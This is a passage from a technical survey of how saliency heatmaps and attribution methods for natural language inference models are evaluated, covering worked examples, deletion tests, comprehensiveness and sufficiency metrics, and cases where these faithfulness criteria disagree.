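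They also computed the saliency of the LSTM gates, which control how much information the network keeps at each word. For the neutral example, saliency was concentrated on *with her family*. Without that phrase, the label would be entailment. For the contradiction, the first LSTM had high saliency at *taking* and *in*, and the second mainly at *nap*. The LSTMs that read the sentence backward sometimes emphasised other words. One prediction therefore has several saliency maps, and an author can choose which to discuss.

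The most informative example compares two sizes of ESIM, with 50- and 300-dimensional vectors. The hypothesis was "A man ordered a book". In one premise John ordered a book from Amazon, and in the other Mary did. The small model predicted neutral for both, while the large one predicted entailment for John and contradiction for Mary. Their attention maps were similar, but the small model's saliency was highest at *ordered* and the large model's at the pairing of the name with *man*. Ghaeini and colleagues inferred that only the large model uses the gender of the name, an inference that fits both that model's predictions and its heatmap.

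### BERT and ELECTRA on the same pair

Feldhus, Schwarzenberg and Möller (2021) published *THERMOSTAT*, a collection of over 200,000 ready-made explanations. To demonstrate it, they selected an MNLI pair for which BERT predicted entailment and ELECTRA, another pretrained transformer, correctly predicted contradiction. The heatmaps come from occlusion, which hides parts of the input and records how the score changes. The phrase "can be lost in an instant" got little importance for BERT and much more for ELECTRA. Feldhus and colleagues found this plausible because the phrase is evidence for contradiction.

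Each heatmap explains the label that its own model preferred, so BERT's map shows support for entailment and ELECTRA's shows support for contradiction. BERT's map therefore doesn't establish that the model ignored the phrase. Suppose BERT's logits were 2.0 for entailment and 1.8 for contradiction, and hiding the phrase lowered the contradiction logit to 0.5 but left the entailment logit unchanged. The phrase would then score zero in the entailment heatmap, even though it strongly raised BERT's contradiction logit. Heatmaps of the contradiction logit for both models would show whether this happened.

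The choice of method matters too. Feldhus and colleagues compared integrated gradients with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the predictions on altered copies of the input. For BERT on MNLI, the two methods' rankings had a Kendall's $\tau$ of only 0.10, so another method could easily have given the phrase a different score.

### Scores for pairs of words

An ordinary heatmap gives each word one score, so it can't show which premise word the model compared with which hypothesis word. The pair about the smiling children and the frowning kids has seven premise words and four hypothesis words, so the heatmap gives 11 scores for 28 possible pairings.

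Different comparisons can produce identical word scores. With the premise "The boy is smiling and the girl is frowning" and the hypothesis "The boy is frowning and the girl is smiling", one model could compare each child's expression across the sentences, pair *smiling* with *frowning* twice, and predict contradiction. Another could match only repeated words, pair *smiling* with *smiling* and *frowning* with *frowning*, and predict entailment. If each pairing has a score of 1 and its two words share it equally, all four words get 0.5 in both models, and only the pair scores distinguish the sensible comparison from simple word matching.

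Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, obtained pair scores for BERT by applying integrated gradients to the attention weights. For head $h$ in a layer with attention weights $A$, the scores are

$$\mathrm{Attr}_h(A) = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\, d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the model's output. The path starts with no attention at all in that layer ($\alpha = 0$) and ends with the actual weights ($\alpha = 1$). Hao and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps. By completeness, the scores of one layer add up to the change in output that its attention produces. On the way, however, each position's weights add up to less than 1, which the softmax never produces, so the method averages gradients over states that the network doesn't reach in normal use.

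In an MNLI pair that BERT labelled as a contradiction, one head placed large attention weights on SEP, but these connections got low attribution scores. The highest scores linked *don't* in the first sentence to *I know* in the second. This is a more useful explanation than colouring the three words separately because it shows which words conflict, but the map covers only one of BERT's 144 heads.

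To explain a whole prediction, Hao and colleagues add up the scores over the heads of each layer, keep the strong connections and assemble them into a tree. In an entailment example from MNLI, the tree gathers the first sentence at *supplement* and part of the second at *add something extra*, then connects the two and ends at CLS. They infer that BERT first combines words within each sentence and then matches the sentences. The connections may well reflect this, but the hierarchy is partly a product of the algorithm, which adds each word only once and so would build a tree for any model.

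Pair scores also have limits. Deeper layers mix information from different words, so a connection between two positions isn't strictly a connection between two words. Comparisons made in the feed-forward networks have no attention score of their own. Pair scores can express more than word scores, but comparative tests are needed to show whether they are more faithful.

### From a heatmap to an attack

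Hao and colleagues also used their scores to change BERT's predictions. They extracted the highest-scoring word pairs from 3,000 inputs and inserted those words into other examples at the same relative positions. In one contradiction, the top pairs were *floods* with *ice* and *Iowa* with *Florida*. Inserting these words turned entailment and neutral predictions into contradiction. The table lists the most damaging insertion for each MNLI label.

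| Correct label before insertion | Accuracy before | Inserted words | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contradiction | 84.94% | *also*, *sometimes*, *S* | 34.17% |
| Entailment | 82.87% | *with*, *math* | 0.80% |
| Neutral | 82.00% | *floods*, *Iowa*, *ice*, *Florida* | 34.77% |

Hao and colleagues conclude that BERT relies too heavily on a few word patterns, and that entailment is especially vulnerable because models depend on matching words. The attack is better evidence than a heatmap because it changes the input and measures the effect, but it relies on the original label still being correct. If the premise says that a man is asleep and the hypothesis becomes "A man is sleeping with math", the premise no longer supports the whole hypothesis, so rejecting entailment is reasonable. If the attack puts *Iowa* in one sentence and *Florida* in the other, contradiction may be the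 right answer, as it was for the boats that sank in two different oceans.

Adding words to the premise would seldom invalidate an entailment, but adding them to the hypothesis often would, so it matters which sentence the attack changed. The paper's introduction says that the entailment attack changed the premise, but its results section says that *with* and *math* went into the second sentence, which is normally the hypothesis. The published results also include no comparison with random words and no human relabelling of the altered pairs, so they don't show how much of the fall to 0.80% is due to the attribution scores. Hao and colleagues do report that the attack depends on the order and position of the inserted words, which suggests that BERT responds to more than a change in meaning.

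### Reading a heatmap for each label

A contradiction often depends on two clashing words, so a heatmap should normally show strong colour in both sentences, such as on *smiling* in one and *frowning* in the other. Colour on *children* and *kids* would also make sense, since the contradiction depends on these words referring to the same people. Colour on the hypothesis alone may mean that the model has learned a shortcut, but some relevance rules can produce this pattern even when the model compares the sentences.

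Entailment is harder to recognise because every part of the hypothesis needs support. *NLIZE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which "A boy ate an apple" entails "A kid ate fruit". A heatmap that highlights only *apple* and *fruit* looks reasonable but doesn't show whether the model also matched *boy* to *kid*. One way to test this is to change *boy* to *dog* and see whether the prediction changes. A heatmap that highlights the whole hypothesis doesn't prove that the model found support for each part either, since a model that only counts related words could produce the same heatmap.

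Entailment also has a direction. "A boy ate an apple" entails "A kid ate fruit", but the reverse is not true, even though the same words correspond. Even a perfect table of pair scores may therefore look the same whichever sentence is the premise. It can show which words the model compared, but not whether the model took into account that "apple" is more specific than "fruit".

A pair is neutral when the premise lacks the information needed to decide whether the hypothesis is true. "A boy ate an apple" neither supports nor rules out "A boy ate a Fuji apple". A heatmap can colour *Fuji*, and deleting that word would turn the pair into an entailment. But it can't show that the premise leaves out the variety, because no premise word carries this fact. A method that conserves the logit must still distribute the neutral score over the words that are present, apart from what the biases absorb,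 so some premise words may receive relevance for information they don't contain.

A strong colour on *Fuji* also looks the same as a strong colour on a word that contradicts the premise. Readers can tell the cases apart only because they understand the sentences, and they may credit the model with that understanding. Contrasting the neutral score with each of the other two can help distinguish the cases.

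### When the premise is a photo

In *Visual Entailment*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2019) built the SNLI-VE dataset by replacing each SNLI caption with its photo and keeping the hypothesis and label. A pair counts as entailment if the photo gives enough evidence that the hypothesis is true, contradiction if the photo gives enough evidence that the hypothesis is false, and neutral otherwise.

This substitution introduced errors, because a photo usually shows more than its caption mentions. *Fine-Grained Visual Entailment* (2022) reports that earlier work found this had caused substantial label errors in the dataset. The explanations people wrote for the text pairs don't always fit the images either. In a sample of 100 image-sentence pairs, *e-SNLI-VE* (2020) found that only 57% of the explanations for correctly labelled pairs were relevant. When a heatmap seems to disagree with the label, the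 label may therefore be wrong.

*VEglue* (2024) pairs a photo of a boy with a hypothesis that mentions a boy and a girl, and labels the pair a contradiction. The girl's absence decides the label, but a region map can't show it because the photo has no region to colour for her. When the premise is an image, missing evidence can therefore be a problem for contradiction as well as for neutral pairs.

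Xie and colleagues present two attention maps from their models as explanations of correct predictions. For the hypothesis "A human playing guitar", the model attended to the guitar and predicted entailment. For "Two children are swimming in the ocean", it attended to the children and the sand and predicted contradiction. Yet a model that received only the hypothesis reached 66.71% accuracy on the test set, against 71.16% for their best model with the photo. The best model may use the photo more than this small difference suggests. Still, the guitar map can't rule out that the model would have predicted entailment for almost any photo, but swapping the photo would test this.

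*AlignVE* (2022) draws a separate map for each hypothesis word, showing which image region corresponds to it. In one example, the photo shows a man about to leave a swimming pool, and the hypothesis contradicts it. The words *man* and *pool* matched the right regions, but *laying* and *by* matched only weakly. *AlignVE* infers that the model can understand contradiction. The maps are not enough to support this conclusion, because a word that the photo neither supports nor contradicts should also match weakly.

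*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) audits how papers use a popular gradient heatmap. It notes that researchers often read such maps as evidence of visual grounding, meaning that the model linked the text to the right part of the image. It asks authors to specify the target, the words involved, and whether they combined scores across words, heads or layers. For visual entailment, a map for the word *guitar* measures something different from a map for the label *entailment*, even if both highlight the guitar.

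### Judging written explanations by their attributions

Some models explain their answers in sentences. In e-ViL, a benchmark for such models, people rate the explanations on tasks that include visual entailment and questions about photos. These ratings measure plausibility, so *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022) proposes using attributions to measure faithfulness. It studies e-UG, in which one transformer predicts the label and passes its internal features to GPT-2, which writes the explanation.

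Ambsdorf computed two sets of integrated gradients for each example, one for the predicted label and one for the words of the explanation. He argued that if the explanation describes how the model reached its label, the label and the explanation should depend on similar inputs. He measured the cosine similarity of the two sets, separately for the words and the image, and rescaled it so that 1 means the same direction and 0.5 means no similarity.

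In the original e-UG, GPT-2 also receives the hypothesis (or question) and the predicted label as text. It can use these to write a convincing justification without relying on the first transformer's features. Ambsdorf expected removing the extra text to make the explanations more faithful.

| Extra text given to GPT-2 | Visual entailment: words | Visual entailment: image | Photo questions: words | Photo questions: image |
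| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hypothesis or question, and label | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Label only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Hypothesis or question only | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| None | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

The expected increase appeared only for the words in visual entailment. For the image, similarity stayed near 0.5. For photo questions, the original model had the highest word similarity. Ambsdorf suggests that the image had little influence on most of the explanation's words, so the attributions there may be mostly noise. Two other measures, based on removing inputs, barely correlated with attribution similarity across individual examples.

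These results assume that integrated gradients are faithful, as Ambsdorf states explicitly. If they gave high scores to rare words regardless of what the model used, the label and the explanation could have similar attributions even if the model relied on different words for each. If they were noisy, a faithful explanation could get a low score. The results therefore aren't independent evidence that integrated gradients work.

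Even with perfect attributions, the score could not establish that an explanation is faithful, because it ignores what the explanation says. A model might answer contradiction whenever it reads *frowning*, then rely on the same word to write that the children can't smile and frown at once. The attributions would match, but the explanation would describe a comparison the model never made. Ambsdorf acknowledges that two processes can depend on the same inputs and do different things with them, so he treats similarity as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

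His experiments also show that the quality of an explanation's text reveals little about whether the model used the image. When GPT-2 received only the hypothesis and the label, with no information from the image, its explanations scored 19.15 on METEOR, which measures agreement with human-written text, compared with 19.24 for the original model. For a photo of someone on a horse, the version without image information explained a contradiction by claiming that a person can't be at a diner and at a restaurant at the same time.

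### What one example can establish

Researchers usually choose which example to print in a case study. Feldhus and colleagues are unusually open about this: a comment in their code describes the selected pair as "short & interesting". A hand-picked example is fine for demonstrating software, but it is weak evidence about the method. If a useless method produced a convincing heatmap for 5% of inputs by chance, a researcher with 1,000 sentence pairs would have about 50 convincing heatmaps to choose from. Printing a random sample would largely solve this problem.

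A heatmap can look convincing for the wrong reason if the model reacts only to *frowning* but the method also highlights *smiling*. More heatmaps wouldn't expose such a model, but changing the premise could.

Case studies are better at suggesting what to change. Liu and colleagues observed that language researchers often start with a simple example, replace a word or phrase and watch the prediction, and they designed the NLIZE tool to support this. The tool also lets researchers alter the attention inside the model. In the John and Mary example, one could try many male and female names in the premise, keep the rest of the pair fixed, and count how often the large model's label changes with the gender of the name.

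## Deletion tests

A deletion test removes the words that a heatmap ranks highest, runs the model again and measures how far the probability of the original label falls. If *smiling* and *frowning* drove the contradiction label, removing them should lower its probability. The test can cover thousands of pairs, and nobody has to judge whether the highlighted words look sensible. It is difficult to decide what should replace the removed words and how large a fall should count as evidence.

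### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues introduced the two standard measures in 2020 for ERASER, a benchmark of explanations for text models. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write them as

$$\mathrm{COMP} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \mathrm{SUFF} = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

Here $R$ is the set of selected words, $x^{\setminus R}$ is the input without them, and $x^{R}$ is the input with only those words. The score $s$ is the probability of the label that the model predicted for the full input, even if another label becomes more probable once words are removed.

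Suppose a model gives contradiction a probability of 0.95 for the premise "Children smiling and waving at a camera" and the hypothesis "The kids are frowning", and the heatmap ranks *smiling* and *frowning* highest. Deleting those two words leaves "Children and waving at a camera" and "The kids are", and the probability falls to 0.40. Comprehensiveness is the size of this drop, 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55. With only *smiling* as the premise and *frowning* as the hypothesis, the probability is 0.90, so sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. A good heatmap has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, because a lower score means the words are closer to being sufficient.

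A model that answers contradiction whenever it reads *frowning* could also produce scores this good. Neither score would show that *smiling* played no part, because both are calculated on the selected words as a block. Removing the words one at a time would expose the error. Deleting either word should cause a drop of about 0.55 if the model compares the sentences, but deleting *smiling* would have no effect if the model uses the shortcut.

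A heatmap ranks all the words, so the tester must also decide how many to remove. Liu and colleagues average over the top 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, adds 1%, rounds up and drops duplicates. For the 11 words of the example, this gives sets of one, two, three and six words. Averaging helps only if the ranking is wrong near the top. If the heatmap ranks *frowning* first and *smiling* second, no set contains *smiling* alone, so the test does not reveal the shortcut.

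Atanasova and colleagues used an older measure in their 2020 diagnostic study of explanations for text classifiers. It tracks the model's performance instead of its probability. The tester masks the highest-scoring 0, 5, 10, 20% and so on up to 90% of the tokens and computes the area under the resulting curve, much as in the ImageNet tests of relevancy maps. Because performance depends on the correct labels, a pair that the model got wrong at first and right after the masking counts against the heatmap, even if the heatmap highlighted exactly the words that caused the error.

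The result also depends on whether the fall is measured in probability or log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. A fall from 0.99 to 0.95 is smaller in probability than one from 0.60 to 0.50, but larger in log-odds (1.65 against 0.41). Delaunay reports both scales, and the highest-scoring method sometimes differs between them. On a set of synthetic emergency-room notes with three urgency levels, LIME had the highest comprehensiveness in probability (0.464), while KernelSHAP, an estimate of Shapley values, had the highest in log-odds (2.868).

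### What random words would do

Removing almost anything from a short sentence damages it, so a comprehensiveness score needs a baseline. Delaunay's audit of e-SNLI includes a random ranking for this purpose. The audit uses Tev1-0.8B, a Together AI model that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of generating text. It labels 86.3% of his e-SNLI pairs correctly. The table gives his results for the three-way label, with words either deleted or replaced by a mask token.

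| Ranking | Comprehensiveness, deletion | Sufficiency, deletion | Comprehensiveness, mask | Sufficiency, mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | 0.591 | 0.277 | 0.526 | 0.394 |
| LIME | 0.663 | 0.289 | 0.577 | 0.388 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.658 | 0.260 | 0.584 | 0.383 |
| KernelSHAP on log-odds | 0.664 | 0.287 | 0.598 | 0.402 |
| Random | 0.195 | 0.528 | 0.297 | 0.511 |

Deleting random words lowers the probability by 0.195, so roughly 0.47 of LIME's 0.663 is due to its ranking, which is still a big advantage. The sufficiency results are less impressive. Even with the best method, the probability falls by 0.26 when only the top words remain. This is unsurprising for NLI, because the average includes very small sets of words, and a single word can't contain a comparison between two sentences. On the emergency-room notes, by contrast, KernelSHAP's sufficiency was −0.065, meaning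 the model was more confident when given only the top words than when given the full note.

None of these methods uses gradients or relevance propagation. They all score words by removing some and measuring the change in the same probability that the test uses, so the test favors them. When the test deletes a single word, no method can beat leave-one-out, because it ranks first the word whose deletion lowers that probability most. A gradient heatmap that scores lower on this test might be less faithful, or it might just measure something other than the effect of deleting words.

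In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) measured how often a raw score and a comparison with random deletions lead to different verdicts. They removed steps from the written reasoning of ten commercial and open models rather than words highlighted by a heatmap, but the arithmetic is the same. A configuration passed on the raw score if its comprehensiveness was above 0.5, and on the random comparison if the chosen steps beat random ones at least 55% of the time. The verdicts differed in 53 of 120 configurations, and the raw score was more favourable in 49 of those. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on film reviews, the raw score was 0.86, but the chosen steps beat random ones only 20% of the time.

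### Seven language models on e-SNLI

Basu and Chakraborty's main experiment concerns heatmaps. They took seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, ranked the input tokens by attention (averaged over all layers and heads) or by gradient, kept the top 20%, and either deleted the rest or replaced it. They then computed how much of the prediction survived:

$$\mathrm{NSR} = \frac{s(x^R) - s(\varnothing)}{s(x) - s(\varnothing)}$$

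where $s(\varnothing)$ is the probability of the label when the prompt contains no text to classify. If that were 0.35 in the example, keeping *smiling* and *frowning* would give (0.90 − 0.35) / (0.95 − 0.35) = 0.92, so 92% of the prediction would survive.

For each input, they repeated the deletion with 50 random sets of words of the same size. The win rate is the share of those sets that the heatmap's words beat, and a useless heatmap would achieve 50%. They also calculated a p-value by adding 1 to the number of random sets that did at least as well as the heatmap's words and dividing by 51. A heatmap that beats 46 of 50 sets has a win rate of 92% but a p-value of 5/51, or 0.098. One sentence pair can therefore establish very little, and the reported win rates are averages over up to 500 examples per dataset.

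They replace words using what they call retrieval infill, which fills each gap with a token drawn from another example, after excluding a list of tokens that suggest a label. This keeps the input at its original length. The table gives win rates in percent on e-SNLI for five of the models.

| Model | Attention, deletion | Attention, infill | Gradient, deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 64.0 | 68.2 | 29.5 |
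| LFM2 | 66.6 | 65.5 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 86.4 | 42.6 | 83.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 85.2 | 74.0 | 97.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 77.3 | 77.5 | 53.9 |

On the same NLI dataset and with the same test, gradients were faithful for Llama 3.1 but not for GPT-2. For Llama 3.1, the top fifth of tokens by gradient preserved the prediction better than nearly every random set, and the win rate was still 90.1% with infill. For GPT-2, random tokens usually preserved the prediction better.

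However, there are three reasons to give GPT-2's result less weight. Its accuracy on e-SNLI was between 31% and 34% depending on the prompt, which is no better than guessing among three labels. A heatmap can be faithful to a bad model, but there is little NLI reasoning here to explain. The gradient win rate also depended heavily on the prompt. It was 14.7% with the standard prompt, 24.0% with a second one, and 68.6% with one that offered true, false and undetermined as answers. Finally, the formula can give misleading scores for a model that strongly prefers one label. If GPT-2 gives its answer a higher probability with no text than with the full text, the denominator is negative, and a set of words that preserves less of the probability gets a higher score. Basu and Chakraborty note that win rates stay stable when the denominator is small, but a negative denominator would reverse every comparison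 for that input.

For Llama 3.2, attention scored 86.4%, clearly better than random, when Basu and Chakraborty deleted the other words, but 42.6%, somewhat worse than random, when they replaced those words instead (infill). They conclude that faithfulness depends on the method of intervention. That is a fair warning, though the scores for the other six models changed much less. Llama 3.1 lost 11 points, and none of the remaining five changed by more than about 4, including Mistral (71.1% to 67.5%) and DeepSeek (63.7% to 65.5%). Over all four datasets, the choice of method moved 5 of 28 attention results across Basu and Chakraborty's 55% threshold for positive evidence.

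They recommend attention for NLI. The deletion results support that for most of the models, but not for Llama 3.1. With infill, the gradient also beat attention on Llama 3.2, by 83.4% to 42.6%. Testing both methods on the model in question would be safer.

The test keeps the top words and changes the rest, so it measures whether the top words are sufficient but not what happens when they are removed. This gap matters more for NLI than for sentiment. The 97.2% for Llama 3.1 is good evidence that its gradients identify words that are enough to preserve the label, but not that the model needs those words.

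An appendix covers BERT-base, which is closer to the classifiers used in this field. On 417 e-SNLI pairs, all four methods tested (LIME, integrated gradients, attention and gradients) beat random sets by a statistically significant margin on 0% of pairs. On long film reviews, gradients did so 57.4% of the time. Short inputs may be part of the reason. In an 11-word pair, 19 of the 55 possible two-word sets share at least one word with the heatmap's top two, which means many random sets will do nearly as well. The methods may still beat random sets on average, but these results give little reason to trust any single heatmap.

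Basu and Chakraborty also tested whether win rates on e-SNLI correlated with the overlap between each heatmap's top tokens and human highlights, using GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral. They found no detectable correlation. In samples of 351 to 493 pairs, no coefficient exceeded 0.04 in absolute value. They estimate that samples of about 400 would probably have revealed a correlation of 0.14 or more, so a weaker one could still exist. The comparison leaves out both Llama models, where gradients did best, and includes one model that performed at chance level.

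### Cut sentences are unfamiliar inputs

The main objection to deletion tests is that the altered sentences are out-of-distribution inputs. A model trained on complete captions has probably never seen the hypothesis "The kids are". If its contradiction probability falls when *frowning* is deleted, the word may have mattered, or the model may not respond sensibly to an incomplete sentence. Hase, Xie and Bansal raised this objection in 2021, and Basu and Chakraborty base their argument on it.

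The result of a deletion test can depend on how the tokens are removed. When Basu and Chakraborty tested GPT-2 on 100 short film reviews, attention had a win rate of 59.8% when they deleted the other tokens, but 12.9% when they replaced them with an unknown-word token and 13.4% with a padding token. The heatmaps were the same each time. Basu and Chakraborty call the masked outputs degenerate and don't use masking for language models of this type.

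Delaunay's table contains a subtler sign of the same effect. Comprehensiveness falls for every attribution method when words are masked instead of deleted, which he takes as confirmation that the mask token is unfamiliar to the model. The random baseline is stronger evidence, because its comprehensiveness rises by about half, to 0.297. Part of the drop in predicted probability under masking therefore comes from the mask token itself. The gap between KernelSHAP and the random baseline shrinks from 0.463 with deletion to 0.287 with masking.

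In NLI, the damage also depends on which sentence loses a word. Deleting *smiling and* from the premise leaves "Children waving at a camera", which is still a complete caption. Because it no longer conflicts with frowning, a competent model should move to neutral, and the fall in contradiction measures what the tester intended. But if *frowning* is deleted from the hypothesis, what remains cannot be true or false. A heatmap could therefore gain comprehensiveness merely by ranking hypothesis words first. Comparison with random word sets of equal size corrects for the average damage, but it corrects for this difference between sentences only if the tester also matches how many words each set takes from each sentence.

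### Three replies

The first reply is retrieval infill, which preserves length. Basu and Chakraborty describe it as an in-distribution alternative to deletion. That is hard to accept, because their own example turns a phrase from a film review into "gorgeous a seductive an", and no model learned from text like that either. Infill produces a second kind of unnatural input, but agreement between two flawed tests is better evidence than either one alone. The two tests agree for attention on Qwen 2.5, at 77.3% and 77.5%.

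Infill also has a weakness specific to NLI. The list of excluded tokens is meant to stop the new words from revealing the label. For sentiment, one can list words such as *awful*, but contradiction has no such vocabulary apart from negation and a few other cues, because it depends on how the two sentences relate. If the fill replaces *children* with *dog* and leaves *kids* in the hypothesis, it creates a new mismatch that might itself support contradiction. Basu and Chakraborty audited their fills on e-SNLI and found that nine fragments of label-related words had survived a list of 13, for an estimated contamination rate of 0.06%. Because they counted suspicious tokens, they would have missed an otherwise harmless word that clashes with the other sentence. Separate win rates for entailment, neutral and contradiction would show whether this matters.

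Another reply is to retrain the model. In the ROAR procedure of Hooker and colleagues, the tester removes the highlighted features from the training data and trains the model again, so that inputs with gaps are no longer unfamiliar to it. F-Fidelity, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2025, fine-tunes the model on altered inputs instead. Basu and Chakraborty object that this tests a different model from the one in use, and takes hours for each dataset where their own test takes minutes. The first objection is more serious, because a retrained network can learn to rely on whatever remains. If the original model used *frowning* and the retrained one learns to use some odd combination of *kids* and *are*, accuracy may hardly fall even though the heatmap was right about the original.

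The third is to build models that expect missing words. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs that learned to reconstruct text with masked tokens. The share of masked tokens in training ranges from none to all, so the model has learned how to respond when a position carries no information. Madsen and colleagues argue that removing a word is therefore in-distribution by construction.

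This is the most satisfying answer in principle, because for such a model the hypothesis "The kids are" followed by a mask clearly means that the kids are doing something unknown. But learning to reconstruct masked text doesn't guarantee that a model will judge entailment sensibly on masked sentences, and that would need its own test. Nor does this approach help with existing models. BERT also saw mask tokens in its original training, but fine-tuning a classifier only on complete sentence pairs doesn't teach it which label to give a pair with gaps.

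One can also avoid removal altogether and compare a pair with its translation, as Zaman and Belinkov did.

### Relevance propagation under deletion

The tests so far used attention, gradients or removal-based methods. In *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information*, Song, Cui and colleagues (2024) ran a deletion test of relevance propagation with BERT-base on five classification datasets, including the NLI dataset MNLI. Their method follows Chefer and colleagues' rules for the first version of the relevancy map, but lets relevance pass only through attention heads that Song and colleagues consider important.

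Two kinds of head qualify. A positional head gives its highest weight to the same relative position, such as the previous token, more than 80% of the time. A syntactic head links words in one of four grammatical relations (verb and subject, verb and object, noun and adjective, or word and adverb) clearly more often than it would by always attending to the relation's most common position. Song and colleagues set all other heads to zero, rescale what is left so that the total relevance stays the same, and then continue as in the original method.

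They measure the average fall in the predicted label's probability when they remove the top tokens, and a logarithmic version of it. They report an improvement of over 3.56% over earlier methods on these two measures for classification. They take this as evidence that the other heads carry irrelevant information that distorts the explanation.

This result is curious for NLI because the mask would remove exactly the heads that compare the two sentences. All four grammatical relations hold within one sentence, so a head that links *smiling* in the premise to *frowning* in the hypothesis is not syntactic in this sense. It isn't positional either, since the distance between such words varies from pair to pair. If the heatmaps do well on MNLI anyway, BERT may compare the sentences mostly in other ways, the remaining heads may still lead to the same words, or the deletion test may not be sensitive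 to the comparison. One could find out by masking only the heads that link the sentences and checking whether the MNLI score changes.

Liu and colleagues compared both versions of the relevancy map with other methods, using questions about photos instead of NLI. They tested VisualBERT and LXMERT and averaged the results over three ways of removing a token: cutting it out, zeroing the attention to it, and replacing it with a mask token (or with zeros for an image region).

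| Heatmap | Top token has the wrong sign (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 46.8% | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 45.4% | 0.136 | 0.150 |
| Rollout | 43.4% | 0.073 | 0.190 |
| Gradient × input | 50.1% | 0.090 | 0.159 |
| Integrated gradients | 41.9% | 0.120 | 0.139 |
| Relevancy map, first version | 26.5% | 0.194 | 0.123 |
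| Relevancy map, second version | 21.2% | 0.318 | 0.093 |

The second version leads on all three measures, and by a wide margin on comprehensiveness. Rollout does no better than random scores on sufficiency. The relevancy maps also beat rollout on ImageNet, but by a smaller margin.

### Does the top word support the label?

The first column of the table comes from Liu and colleagues' polarity test. It takes the token with the largest score in absolute value, removes it, and computes the change in the probability of the predicted label:

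$$\Delta C = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus \{i\}})$$

If the score is positive, the token supposedly supports the label, so removing it should lower the label's probability and $\Delta C$ should be positive. The method fails on that input if the score and $\Delta C$ have opposite signs. For example, this would happen if a heatmap gave *waving* its strongest positive score, but removing the word raised the contradiction probability from 0.95 to 0.97, which would mean that *waving* had been lowering the probability.

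Ordinary deletion scores tend not to reflect failures on the polarity test. When Liu and colleagues grouped examples by how often a method failed that test, comprehensiveness and sufficiency were nearly the same in every group. They suggest that averaging over many tokens hides an error in the first token.

On the photo questions, the top token in even the second version of the relevancy map suppressed the answer about one time in five. A reader of the map would take each of these tokens as support for the answer. Clipping could be the cause, but the test doesn't show whether it is.

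The gradient's sign only partly explains why these maps are better than attention. In a separate comparison on photo questions, raw attention failed 40% of the time. Multiplying it by the sign of the gradient reduced this to 27%, by the size of the gradient to 25%, and by the full gradient to 6%. Size alone helps because it shifts the top score to tokens that the prediction depends on, and these usually support the prediction.

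Liu and colleagues did include SNLI, but only with LSTMs and convolutional networks that had one attention layer. Averaged over all the non-transformer models and their datasets, gradient × input failed 12.1% of the time and integrated gradients 9.5%. On the two transformers these rates rose to 50.1% and 41.9%, so gradient × input did no better than chance. The transformers were also tested on different tasks, but when Liu and colleagues added layers to their text models in another experiment, almost every method failed more often. The good results from SNLI-era models are therefore weak evidence about gradient heatmaps for BERT, and the rates for relevancy maps on questions about photos may not hold for sentence pairs.

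The test also counts only the direction of a change, not its size, so a rise of 0.001 is as much a failure as a rise of 0.3. If a pair contains redundant evidence, such as a hypothesis that the kids are "frowning and crying", removing one of the two words may barely affect the label, and whether the heatmap passes could then depend on noise.

### Criteria that reverse each other's rankings

Shanklin and colleagues prove that the more faithful of two heatmaps of the same prediction does not always score better on all three of these common criteria: comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. Infidelity measures the error in using a heatmap's scores to predict how far the output will change. In their example, it is the average squared difference between each feature's score and the fall in output when that feature alone is removed.

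The example has four features and an output of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Each of three heatmaps selects its two highest-scoring features.

| Scores | Selected features | Output with only these | Output without these | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
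| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 7 | 5 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 6 | 1 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first heatmap perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, so it has an infidelity of 0, but it ranks last on the other two criteria. The second scores best on sufficiency and the third on comprehensiveness. The output behaves normally, since adding a feature never lowers it. The criteria disagree because infidelity here uses only single removals, sufficiency uses the selected pair, and comprehensiveness uses the pair that is left over.

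This constructed case proves that reversals are possible, not that they are common, but they could also occur in NLI. In the original example, a model that compares the sentences needs *smiling*, but *smiling* without a hypothesis is not enough for any label, so that word alone would have good comprehensiveness and bad sufficiency. The opposite can happen with the hypothesis "The kids are frowning and crying". *Smiling* and *frowning* are enough for a contradiction, but without them, a caption of children waving at a camera may still seem to conflict with kids who are crying.

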